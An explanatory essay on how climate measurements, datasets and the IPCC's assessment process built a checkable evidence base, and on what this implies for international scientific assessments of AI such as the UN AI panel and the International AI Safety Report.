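# Climate records and the IPCC as a model for a shared evidence base on AI

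## What is being compared, and why do people turn to climate?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. It grew out of work that followed meetings in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985, where scientists discussed the warming climate and the apparent role of human activity. In 1995, IPCC authors reported "a discernible human influence on global climate", according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Governments negotiate over emissions separately, under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes the IPCC's assessments as the scientific foundation of the Paris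 Agreement and later climate talks.

Since 2023, company heads, academics and UN officials have asked for something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments disagree about what AI can do and how fast it is improving, as well as what to do with it. The United Nations (2026) said governments were making consequential decisions amid "rapidly changing, often conflicting sources of evidence".

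There are now two international assessments of AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is in its second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN AI panel, is a group of 40 experts that works under General Assembly resolution 79/325 and published a preliminary report in July 2026. People often compare the UN AI panel with the IPCC, but the comparison is looser than it sounds because the IPCC is only one part of the system for gathering and assessing climate evidence, and was added late.

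### The four layers of the climate arrangement

Climate evidence starts with measurements. Somebody reads a thermometer at a weather station, or fills a flask with air so that a laboratory can measure the carbon dioxide in it.

Scientists can learn very little about the planet from a single reading, so they gather many thousands, correct for changes in instruments and sites, and publish datasets, such as the average temperature of the Earth's surface for each year since the nineteenth century. An observational record is a long series of this kind that tracks one quantity by documented methods and stays comparable over time. Such a record is useful in an argument because critics can recalculate the results from the original readings.

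The third layer is assessment, a structured review in which experts judge what existing research shows, without doing new research. The IPCC works at this layer and "does not conduct its own research, run models or make measurements" (IPCC, 2024). Its authors review published research (over 66,000 sources for the Sixth Assessment Report) and state their findings in calibrated language, which uses fixed words for levels of confidence and probability. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Governments then approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line.

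Negotiation comes last. Delegates meet under the UNFCCC and bargain over targets, money and deadlines.

Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, and people built them roughly from the bottom up. Thermometer records already went back more than a century when the IPCC began work.

### What there is to measure in AI

Arguments about international oversight of AI are mostly about general-purpose AI, which Bengio and his colleagues define as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. ChatGPT, for example, can draft letters, write code and answer questions about a rash. AlphaFold has been enormously useful to biologists, but it is not general-purpose because it only predicts the structures of proteins.

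A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Companies dominate AI development to a degree unmatched in climate science. The UN AI panel reports that 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 came from the private sector.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score models. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, consists of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for general-purpose AI. According to the panel, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, the best models answered 36% of the questions correctly in 2023 and now answer around 95%. When scores are this close to the maximum, the test can hardly separate a very good model from a better one. Researchers call this problem saturation, and climate scientists don't usually face it when they measure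 temperature.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024. A common rule of thumb gives the same figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. For this model, that is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵. Outsiders can repeat this calculation because Meta published both inputs, but they have to estimate when a developer publishes neither.

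The last term, "time horizon", means the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. The success rate matters because a model can complete longer tasks half the time than it can complete reliably. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

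The UN AI panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Doubling every four months multiplies the length by 8 in a year, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 3.3. After two years the factors are 64 and about 11, so two governments that relied on opposite ends of the range would prepare for systems with quite different capabilities.

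### Climate and AI side by side

With these terms in hand, one can find an AI counterpart for every layer.

| Layer | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Thermometer readings, air samples | Benchmark runs, timed tasks, counts or estimates of training compute |
| Datasets | Long series for temperature and carbon dioxide | AI trend data: published series on scores, compute, cost and task length |
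| Assessment | IPCC reports | International AI Safety Report; reports of the UN AI panel |
| Negotiation | Talks under the UNFCCC | Global Dialogue on AI Governance; AI summits |

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, pass through these layers. Testers run a model on the questions to obtain a score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, collects the best published scores into a series. The UN AI panel adapted that data for the first chart in its report, which plots the exam beside two other benchmarks. On 1 July 2026 Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, cited the rise in scores from 8% to 45% at a United Nations briefing. Five days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue with the panel's report in front of them.

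The chain therefore exists for AI, but parts of it are poorly developed. The panel's chart goes back only to January 2024. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, observed that nobody systematically collects or publishes information about what current systems can do and their effects, and that companies guard much of the crucial data. Negotiation is even less developed. According to *Glavni tajnik UN-a*, a Croatian news report from tportal, delegates came to the Geneva meeting to discuss rules, not to conclude an agreement, whereas climate negotiators have had a treaty to work under since 1992.

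Anyone who founds an "IPCC for AI" therefore copies the third layer and assumes the first two already exist. The IPCC can assume this because weather services and laboratories keep measuring whether or not an assessment is due, but it's much less clear that an AI panel can.

The early proposals were inconsistent on this point. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, a *Financial Times* article, Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (2023) praised the IPCC for not doing primary research and wanted an AI panel to avoid it too. Yet they also expected the panel to provide long-term monitoring and early warning, and to help establish which models exist, what their technical specifications are and who deploys them where. In climate, other people do that kind of work before the IPCC begins its review.

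Eight days later, both men and five others published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). It proposed a fact-finding body that would rely on commonly agreed metrics and, where none existed, "would help produce them". That seems to me a sensible way to fill the gap, but it departs from the IPCC model, which leaves measurement to others.

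### What people hoped to gain

The idea gained support quickly in October 2023, in the weeks before the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that oversight of the industry could start with a body similar to the IPCC (Milmo 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was one of the seven signatories of the fuller proposal.

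Suleyman, Hassabis and Amodei all ran AI companies at the time. A panel that finds facts but cannot regulate is about the lightest oversight a company could ask for, and Suleyman and Schmidt presented theirs partly as a step to take before lawmakers charged into "over-regulating". This is a reason to be somewhat careful about motives, but it is hardly an objection to the idea, which people without such a stake soon took up.

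At Bletchley Park, the UK government, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned the assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*. By 2025 academics were borrowing from the IPCC too. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should take on forming consensus, with the IPCC's process as its guide.

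Nearly all of these people want agreement on the facts before bargaining over policy starts. Pouget and colleagues argue that a shared scientific understanding has been "a necessary precondition" for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, though it does not guarantee that countries will cooperate.

The most obvious mechanism behind the claim is that delegates who accept the same description of a problem have one less thing to fight about, and find it harder to present a conflict of interests as a doubt about the evidence. At the July briefing, Ressa hoped that the panel's report would bring UN member countries back to "the same reality". Taking part may also matter. Pouget and colleagues think building consensus is politically valuable in itself, because the officials who work on a text go on to take part in other negotiations.

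The IPCC model also separates scientific assessment from policy recommendations. Bengio told the same briefing that policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, which is why the UN gave the policy discussion to the Global Dialogue. This division long predates the IPCC. Velasco and colleagues trace it to the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, founded in 1955, which evaluates the science and leaves safety standards to other bodies.

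Proponents of a shared evidence base on AI have a further reason, which they call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early, on little evidence, may entrench measures that don't work. If they wait for conclusive data, it may arrive too late to be useful. A panel can't remove this dilemma, but it can tell every government at the same time what researchers know and where the gaps are.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, goes further. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he argues that climate and biodiversity show how such bodies can spur collective action, provided that they balance scientific credibility against political legitimacy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Geneva meeting by announcing that "we have a shared base of evidence", as quoted in National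 Herald's *‘AI at runaway speed’* (2026). The panel had released a preliminary report five days earlier, so his statement is better read as an aspiration than as a description.

I think even the careful version is hard to test. The usual examples are fields where governments had an assessment body and also made some progress, so we can't tell what they would have managed without one. The timing of the climate agreements also weakens any stronger version. Governments adopted the UNFCCC in 1992, about three years before the IPCC's sentence on human influence, so they were evidently able to agree on something before the central scientific question was settled. This history is consistent with a more modest claim, that partial agreement on the facts can be enough to begin with and a growing record can support more demanding agreements later.

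Proponents of using climate as a model acknowledge that AI is the harder case. Pouget and colleagues warn that AI's impacts are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with national strategic interests. Climate scientists have large datasets and models for projecting outcomes, whereas AI researchers have no widely accepted method for long-term forecasting, and their estimates of when AI will reach particular performance thresholds can differ by decades or even centuries.

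The panel of experts and the meeting of governments used for climate can be copied fairly directly for AI, and the UN has already set up versions of both. It is unclear whether the two layers underneath can be copied too. They would require a record of AI that a sceptical government could check for itself, but companies hold much of the data, have a financial stake in the results, and replace their models within months.

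## How did thermometer readings and air samples become a record that critics could check?

Climate scientists also started without such a record. In the early 1950s, some suspected that burning coal and oil was adding carbon dioxide (CO2) to the air, but their few measurements varied too widely to settle the question. There were millions of thermometer readings, but observers had taken them to follow the weather, with instruments and habits that changed over the decades.

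### Carbon dioxide from one mountain

Charles David Keeling began postdoctoral work at the California Institute of Technology in 1953. There he built a precision manometer, an instrument that finds the amount of a gas from its pressure in a known volume at a known temperature, and used it to measure CO2 in air. The Scripps CO2 Program's *The Early Keeling Curve* recounts that he sampled air day and night at Big Sur, on the Californian coast. The CO2 level rose every night, as plants and soils released the gas into a shallow layer of air, and returned to about 310 parts per million (ppm) every afternoon. He found the same afternoon value in the forests of Arizona and the Olympic peninsula. Earlier researchers had missed this regularity because their wet chemical methods were too inaccurate.

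Two of Keeling's backers disagreed about how often to take measurements. Roger Revelle, at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, wanted large surveys of the air and ocean every decade or so. Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau suggested continuous measurement at a new station on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Keeling joined Scripps but set up Wexler's station. The Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons* explains that with only one measurement every ten or twenty years, a critic could reasonably ask whether the later points were consistent with the earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation.

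The analyser at Mauna Loa gave its first reading, 313 ppm of CO2, on 29 March 1958. The level rose until May and then fell until October, which surprised Keeling. When the pattern repeated in 1959, he understood that the plants of the Northern Hemisphere were causing it by taking in CO2 as they grew and releasing it as they decayed. The yearly average rose in 1959 and again in 1960.

The carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa has kept rising. In *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, Betts, Jones and colleagues put the 2025 average at 427.0 ppm, 2.68 ppm above 2024, though the December value was still provisional. The yearly increase averaged 0.86 ppm in the 1960s and 2.41 ppm in the 2010s.

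### Reference gases and a common scale

The current analyser at Mauna Loa, installed in April 2019, measures CO2 indirectly. It sends laser light back and forth between mirrors in a chamber of dried air, then switches the laser off and times how quickly the remaining light fades. CO2 absorbs some of the light, so more CO2 makes it fade faster. The result also depends on temperature and pressure, and any instrument can drift, so staff need something to compare the readings with.

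They use cylinders of air whose CO2 content they already know. Tans and Thoning (2008), in *How CO2 is Measured*, a guide that they last updated in 2020, describe the routine at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the observatory. About every two weeks, staff run five of these standard gases through the analyser and compare each with a separate reference tank. They then fit a curve to the results:

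X = c₀ + c₁Δ + c₂Δ²

X is the CO2 content of a sample, Δ is the difference between the analyser's output for the sample and its output for the reference tank, and the three constants come from the fit. The analyser measures the reference tank every hour, so short-term drift affects both outputs and largely cancels in Δ. The older infrared analyser needed three reference gases every hour, according to NOAA. Staff also run two "target" cylinders, whose contents are known, as if they were unknown samples. If the calculation gives the wrong value for a target, the calibration is faulty.

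Scientists report CO2 as the number of molecules per million molecules of dry air, because humidity would otherwise change the result. If dry air contains 413 ppm of CO2, adding water vapour until it makes up 3% of the air lowers the concentration to about 400.6 ppm, even though the amount of CO2 stays the same.

An error in the cylinders of standard gas would spread to every measurement that depends on them. Laboratories around the world therefore tie their measurements to a single scale under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, climate and water. Scripps maintained the scale until 1995, when NOAA took over. According to NOAA, the scale now rests on 19 primary cylinders, whose CO2 content staff measure with a manometer every two to three years. Staff use the primaries sparingly, to calibrate secondary cylinders, which they then use to calibrate the cylinders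 sent to laboratories and observatories. Kitzis, in *Standard Reference Gases*, puts the output at more than 300 standards a year.

Cylinders can drift too, especially the steel ones that NOAA used in the past. Laboratories send them back for recalibration when about a fifth of the air is left. If the value has changed, scientists can recalculate the atmospheric measurements, because they keep the analyser's raw output as well as the finished figures.

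Hall, Crotwell and colleagues (2021), in *Revision of the World Meteorological Organization Global Atmosphere Watch (WMO/GAW) CO2 calibration*, reported two errors at the top of the calibration chain. NOAA's software had used the value of a gas property at 320 kelvin when the actual temperature was 310 kelvin, which made the results about 0.03 ppm too low. A larger error came from the manometer, which lost a little CO2 during each measurement, probably into its rubber seals. Together the corrections raised the scale by 0.18 ppm at 400 ppm.

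That is about 25 days' worth of growth at the 2025 rate, so it doesn't change the finding that CO2 is rising. But laboratories in the Northern Hemisphere aim to agree within 0.1 ppm, because they use small differences between places to work out where the gas comes from and where it goes. Hall and colleagues reviewed 23 years of manometer measurements and corrected 93% of the original records. For the rest, they couldn't find the raw files or the files held too little data. NOAA told other laboratories that the preferred method was to reprocess their own records from raw data, and that they should not mix the old and new scales in one record.

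NOAA's data from before about 1980 could not be converted and remain on the Scripps scale used at the time, because the uncertainties in the early methods are large compared with any difference between the scales.

### A second set of instruments

A laboratory can calibrate carefully and still be wrong, for example if its pumps or drying equipment alter the air. The best test is for somebody else to measure the same thing in another way. NOAA began its own measurements at Mauna Loa in May 1974, while Scripps continued its series. The two programmes use different analysers, separate calibration scales and different rules for selecting data. Tans and Thoning found that the programmes' monthly means differed by 0.07 ppm on average between 1974 and 2019. They also compared NOAA's analyser readings with measurements of air that staff collect in flasks each week, away from the buildings, using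 a battery-powered pump. The analyser and flask measurements differed by 0.12 ppm on average.

The Scripps and NOAA figures can differ by more for recent months. For May 2026, Scripps reported 432.00 ppm and NOAA 432.3 ppm, though both found an increase of 1.8 ppm from the year before, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). In *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*, NOAA marks its latest year of data as preliminary until it has recalibrated the reference gases and finished other checks.

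A critic might worry more about the choice of data than about the instruments. The Mauna Loa observatory is in the middle of the Pacific, surrounded by miles of bare lava, but on most days warm air rises to it from lower down, where plants have taken up some of the CO2. NOAA wants air that represents a much larger region, so it leaves the hours when this happens out of its averages, along with hours in which the readings vary too much. In 2014, only 3,323 of the year's 8,760 hours (38%) passed every filter. NOAA also publishes the excluded hourly averages wherever it has valid measurements, with a letter beside each giving the reason it was left out, so critics can apply their own filters.

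Measurements from one mountain can't provide a global average. NOAA also has observatories in Alaska, American Samoa and at the South Pole, and it collects air samples from many other sites. To calculate the average, Lan, Tans and Thoning (2025), in *Trends in globally-averaged CO2 determined from NOAA Global Monitoring Laboratory measurements*, fit a smooth curve to the data from each site. They then plot the values against latitude at 48 points in the year and calculate an average from each plot.

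### Building a global temperature series

Scientists could design the CO2 record before they took the first reading, but for temperature they had to use the readings earlier observers had left. HadCRUT5, a temperature dataset from the UK's Met Office and the University of East Anglia, begins in 1850. In *An Updated Assessment of Near-Surface Temperature Change From 1850*, Morice, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) explain how they built it.

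Temperature records start with monthly averages from weather stations. The land dataset has 7,983 stations with enough data to use, up from 4,842 in an earlier version. Most of the new stations were in regions that already had some, so the number of grid values rose by only 9%.

The next step is homogenisation, the removal of jumps caused by changes in the measurements rather than in the climate. Suppose a weather service moves a station from a town to a windy airfield, and its readings drop by 0.6 °C while those of its neighbours stay the same. The move almost certainly caused the drop, so a researcher adjusts one part of the series to match the other. HadCRUT5 mostly uses corrections that national weather services and research projects have already made. NOAA instead runs an automated algorithm on its station data.

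Ocean temperature readings take more work to combine. Sailors used to haul up seawater in buckets, and the water lost heat before they read the thermometer. Later, many ships measured the water in their engine rooms, where it tends to be warmer. Today most readings come from drifting buoys. If researchers joined these readings without adjusting them, they would mistake some of the differences between methods for changes in sea temperature.

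Morice and colleagues report that adjusted sea temperatures show less warming overall than the raw measurements, though people who distrust climate data often suspect that such adjustments create the warming. HadCRUT5 does show more warming than the version before it, partly because the team revised its estimates of the errors in ships' measurements. The paper gives the reasons for this change, so anyone who finds it suspicious can dispute them.

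Scientists then convert the temperatures into anomalies, or differences from each station's average over a fixed period (1961–1990 in HadCRUT5). An example shows why. A cold station averages 5 °C and a warm one averages 15 °C. Both warm by 1 °C, and then the cold station closes.

| | Cold station | Warm station | Plain average | Average anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 °C | 15 °C | 10 °C | 0 °C |
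| Both warm by 1 °C | 6 °C | 16 °C | 11 °C | +1 °C |
| The cold station closes | no data | 16 °C | 16 °C | +1 °C |

The plain average has risen from 10 to 16 °C, although neither place warmed by more than 1 °C. The anomaly is still correct, so closing many cold stations does not by itself produce false warming in these datasets.

Anomalies solve the problem completely only if both places warm at the same rate. If the cold station had warmed by 3 °C before it closed, the true average would be +2 °C, but the surviving station would still show +1 °C. A similar problem arose in the Arctic, which is warming quickly but has few stations. The previous version of HadCRUT left areas without data blank, so it underestimated recent global warming.

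Gridding keeps Europe and the United States, which have many stations, from dominating the global average. Researchers divide the globe into boxes of 5° latitude by 5° longitude, average the anomalies within each box, and weight the boxes by area, since a box at 60° latitude is about half the size of one at the equator. Where a box contains both land and sea, they combine the two anomalies according to the share of each, but they count land with a station as at least 25% so that the data from small islands don't almost disappear.

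HadCRUT5 comes in two forms. One leaves boxes without measurements empty. The other estimates many of them from nearby boxes, using a statistical model of how closely temperatures vary together at different distances, but still leaves out places too far from any measurement. A user who doesn't trust the estimates can use the first form and compare it with the second to see how much difference they make.

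To show the uncertainty in the record, Morice and colleagues publish 200 versions of the dataset, each with a different plausible set of corrections. Nobody knows exactly when ships replaced canvas buckets with rubber ones, for instance, so different versions assume different dates. A researcher can run a calculation on all 200 and see how much the results vary. This covers the errors the team knows how to model, but another group could make different choices from the beginning. The only way to learn how much those choices matter is for another group to build its own dataset.

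### How closely the datasets agree

Several groups have produced their own temperature datasets. Morice and colleagues compared HadCRUT5 with the versions available at the time, including those from NASA, NOAA and Berkeley Earth, a research group in California. They also included ERA5, a dataset from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that combines observations with a weather-forecasting model.

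| Dataset | Land data | Sea data | Method for gaps | Start of series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT5 | CRUTEM5 stations | HadSST4 | Statistical model of nearby temperatures | 1850 |
| NASA GISTEMP | NOAA's station collection | NOAA's ERSST | Stations up to 1,200 km away | 1880 |
| NOAAGlobalTemp | NOAA's station collection | NOAA's ERSST | Typical regional patterns; polar coverage incomplete | 1880 |
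| Berkeley Earth | Its own analysis of stations | HadSST3 | Statistical model of nearby temperatures | 1850 |
| ERA5 | Many kinds of observation, combined in a weather model | As for land | The model fills them | 1979 in this comparison |

The team found the series' global averages "remarkably consistent", and the others generally fell within the uncertainty range of HadCRUT5. The differences are larger in places with few measurements and in the nineteenth century. When scientists measure warming from the late nineteenth century, disagreement about temperatures then leads to different estimates of recent warming, even where the datasets agree about recent decades. The WMO combined these five datasets with a Japanese one and estimated that 2024 was 1.55 °C ± 0.13 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average.

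The five datasets are not all independent, though. NASA and NOAA use the same station collection and the same sea temperatures, so an error in either source would affect both datasets. Morice and colleagues traced most of the remaining differences to how researchers fill gaps and correct the ship data. The agreement is good evidence that no single group's calculations produced the warming, but weaker evidence against errors in the measurements the groups share.

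### Who has to share what

The record depends on countries sharing their readings. Weather services have exchanged data since the nineteenth century because weather often moves in from neighbouring countries. By the early 1990s, some services, particularly in Europe, were selling data and didn't want competitors to get it for free.

WMO members agreed on a compromise in 1995, Resolution 40. Countries had to share "essential" data free of charge and without restrictions. They could attach conditions to "additional" data, mainly to stop others reselling it, but were meant to give researchers free access to the data they exchanged, for non-commercial use. In 2021 the WMO replaced the resolution with its Unified Data Policy, which also covers areas such as the oceans, water and the composition of the atmosphere. Under the new policy, members "shall" exchange core data freely and "should" exchange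 recommended data, though the WMO can do little to a country that refuses.

There is also a shared list of what to measure. The Global Climate Observing System, which the WMO and other international bodies founded in 1992, maintains a list of more than 50 Essential Climate Variables, including surface temperature and carbon dioxide. Each variable must be important for describing the climate and measurable with proven methods at a reasonable cost. The experts who maintain the list specify how accurate the measurements should be and how stable they should be over time. The system gives governments no money to make the measurements.

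Having the list in advance helps in an argument, because a government that could choose each year which quantities mattered could always find a reassuring one.

### The satellite dispute

In 1990 Roy Spencer and John Christy published a temperature series based on satellite measurements instead of weather stations. The satellites detect microwaves from oxygen in the atmosphere, and the strength of these microwaves depends on the air's temperature. The series, now associated with the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), covered nearly the whole globe and showed very little warming. For 1979 to 1995 it showed a cooling of 0.05 °C per decade in the lower atmosphere, while surface measurements showed a warming of about 0.13 °C per decade.

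The satellites observe a thick layer of air, while thermometers sit near the ground. Even so, the gap between the two records was hard to explain, and people who doubted global warming used it to support their case. In 1998, Wentz and Schabel partly explained the gap when they found that drag from thin air was gradually lowering the satellites. The loss of height changed the angle at which the satellites viewed the Earth, which produced a false cooling in the UAH calculation. Correcting for this changed the trend to a warming of 0.07 °C per decade.

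Mears and Wentz found another error in 2005. The time of day at which each satellite passed over a place had also been drifting, so a satellite that first passed at two in the afternoon might pass several hours later after some years. Afternoons are usually warmer than evenings, so the scientists had to correct for the difference. The UAH correction had the wrong sign in the tropics. Spencer and Christy accepted this and revised their global trend from about 0.09 to 0.12 °C per decade.

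The thermometers were mostly vindicated, but the more useful lesson is about access. Wentz and his colleagues at Remote Sensing Systems, a rival group, could examine the problem because they had the same satellite data and knew what Spencer and Christy had done with it. Even so, it took eight years to find the first error and another seven to find the second, and during that time anyone could cite the mistaken series. The two groups still disagree about the exact rate, and UAH gives the lower figure.

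### The stolen emails

In November 2009, a few weeks before the Copenhagen climate conference, someone copied more than 1,000 emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and put them online. The unit produced the land part of HadCRUT. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data and keeping it from people who wanted to check it.

The second accusation had some truth in it. In 2005 Phil Jones, the unit's director, had refused to give station data to Warwick Hughes, an Australian critic, and asked why he should help someone whose aim was to find something wrong with it. Some of the data came from weather services that had restricted its use, so the unit couldn't publish everything. But those restrictions don't explain Jones's attitude, and looking for errors is a good reason to want data.

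The university asked Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, to lead a review. In less than two days, his team downloaded station data from public sources, wrote its own computer code and produced a global land temperature series that closely matched the unit's. The review, published in 2010, concluded that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt, but criticised them for consistently failing to be open. It also said the unit should have published a list of the stations it used.

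Because the university had commissioned the review, critics had some reason to discount its opinion of the scientists, but much less reason to discount the calculation, which they could repeat. In 2011, after the UK's Information Commissioner ruled against the university in one case, the university released nearly all the remaining station data. The main exception was a small group of stations in Poland, whose weather service had refused permission.

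Berkeley Earth was a tougher test of the temperature records. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had publicly criticised climate scientists and thought the existing records might have serious problems. In 2010 he gathered a team, partly funded by a foundation set up by Charles Koch, an industrialist who had given money to groups that opposed climate policy. The team used data from more than 36,000 stations, several times as many as earlier groups. Unlike those groups, it split a station's record wherever the readings suddenly shifted and treated the parts as separate stations, which reduced the need to decide how large a correction to make.

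Muller's team found that the land had warmed by about 0.9 °C since the 1950s, very close to the existing results, and that the growth of cities, which are warmer than the countryside, had made no significant difference to the global trend. In 2012 Muller announced that he had changed his mind and now believed humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming.

Some critics did not follow him. Anthony Watts, who ran a popular sceptical blog, had said in advance that he would accept Berkeley Earth's result even if it proved him wrong. When the result came out, he objected to the methods instead. An open record can't force anybody to agree, but it can make the disagreement more specific, and bystanders can see who has done the calculation.

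### Keeping the measurements going

Checks of this kind depend on continued funding for the readings, which has never been secure for CO2. The Scripps programme shut down for a period in 1964 after Congress ordered budget cuts, and Keeling had to push hard to revive it. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials at two US agencies tried to move all the work to NOAA. At one point Scripps had to make two discoveries a year from the data, even though the programme's job was to measure the same gas in the same way for decades.

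The programme later ran short of money again. In *Scientific American*'s *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*, Keeling's son Ralph, who now runs the programme, said his budget had fallen from around $700,000 a year to about $350,000 after the US National Science Foundation stopped its support. Physics Today's *Atmospheric monitoring program suffers funding loss* (2013) reported that Scripps had asked the public for donations on Twitter.

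In 2025 the threat reached NOAA, which had seemed the safer of the two. In March, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency recommended cancelling the lease on the office in Hilo, Hawaii, whose staff maintain the Mauna Loa measurements. SpaceDaily also reported hundreds of layoffs at NOAA and a plan to cut its budget by $1.6 billion. "This is very rock solid data, but the program that makes this is fragile," Ralph Keeling said. By July the administration was planning to close the observatory, according to *Mauna Loa Observatory captured the reality of climate change* (Sen Gupta, Meissner and Raupach, 2025). An April 2026 report, collected by the journalist Andrew Revkin, describes NOAA defending cuts to research and climate monitoring at a budget hearing.

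Having two programmes protects the record against technical failures and faulty sensors, as R&D World notes, but closing the site would affect both because they share it. When Mauna Loa erupted in November 2022, lava buried the road and both had to stop. They moved temporarily to Maunakea, a volcano about 21 miles to the north, until NOAA staff reached the observatory by helicopter and installed solar panels and batteries.

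If the observatory closed, other stations would still show that global CO2 was rising, but its own record would be interrupted. Scientists could build another station, but they couldn't go back and measure the air of a year they missed, and they would need to run both stations at the same time for a while to be confident that the old and new readings were comparable. As of July 2026 the measurements were continuing, with a monthly average of 431.44 ppm for June. NOAA had reopened the road but was limiting work at the observatory to essential tasks until it finished renovations.

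## How does the IPCC turn research into statements that governments accept?

A long record of temperature and CO2 shows that the planet is warming as CO2 builds up, but not how much of the warming people have caused or what will happen next. Research on those questions fills tens of thousands of papers, many with conflicting findings, and the IPCC has to condense them into a few dozen pages that its 195 member governments will accept.

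The IPCC divides the work among three working groups. The first covers physical science, the second covers the effects of climate change and how people can adapt, and the third covers ways to cut emissions. The physical-science volume of the Sixth Assessment took about four years to produce and came out in August 2021.

### Choosing the questions and the authors

The volume began as an outline, which experts drafted in Addis Ababa in May 2017 and governments approved in Montreal that September. An outline has little more than chapter titles and bullet points, but governments argue over it because it determines what the authors cover. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter De Pryck based partly on her observation of IPCC meetings, reports that some governments have opposed even the term "fossil fuel" at this stage.

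The IPCC then asked for nominations from governments, observer organisations and its Bureau, the scientists whom governments elect to lead an assessment. In January 2018 the Bureau members of the three working groups chose 234 people from 64 countries. They included 31 coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters, 167 lead authors, and 36 review editors, who make sure that authors deal properly with criticism. About 41% came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 63% had never worked on an IPCC report. The IPCC paid none of them a salary.

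Governments nominate many of the candidates, but scientists make the selection. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), the scientists should aim for a range of scientific views and a balance of regions, experience and gender.

### Three drafts and 78,000 comments

The authors assessed more than 14,000 publications available by 31 January 2021. The procedures require them to describe competing views that have significant scientific support, even if they find one view more convincing.

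The 198 chapter authors sent their first draft to outside experts, who returned 23,462 comments, according to an IPCC infographic. Experts and governments sent another 51,387 on the second draft, and governments made 3,158 on the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers. That is 78,007 comments in total, or about 394 per chapter author. They came from 1,891 experts but only 47 governments, fewer than a quarter of the IPCC's members.

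Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts (IPCC, 2024). After the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies. A critic can then look up an objection and see why the authors rejected it, much as a critic of the temperature record can look up an adjustment.

### Fixed words for probability

IPCC authors use two scales of calibrated language, set out in guidance the IPCC issued in 2010. Without calibrated language, one chapter might call a result "probable" and another "expected", and a reader couldn't tell whether the authors meant different things.

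IPCC authors use two scales to describe how certain a finding is. The first is confidence, which runs from very low to very high. Authors judge how much good evidence there is (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). Robust evidence with high agreement justifies high or very high confidence. The second scale is likelihood, which authors use when they can put a probability on a result.

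| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so a result with a probability of 97% is "likely" as well as "extremely likely", and authors should use the narrower term. Some probabilities come from statistics or climate models, but many rest on the authors' judgement, so the percentages can look more exact than they are. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that members of the public took "very likely" to mean a probability well below the IPCC's minimum of 90%.

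### Line-by-line approval

The full volume has about 2,500 pages, and its Summary for Policymakers has about 30. Governments go through only the summary line by line. They "accept" the chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing the wording (IPCC, 2024).

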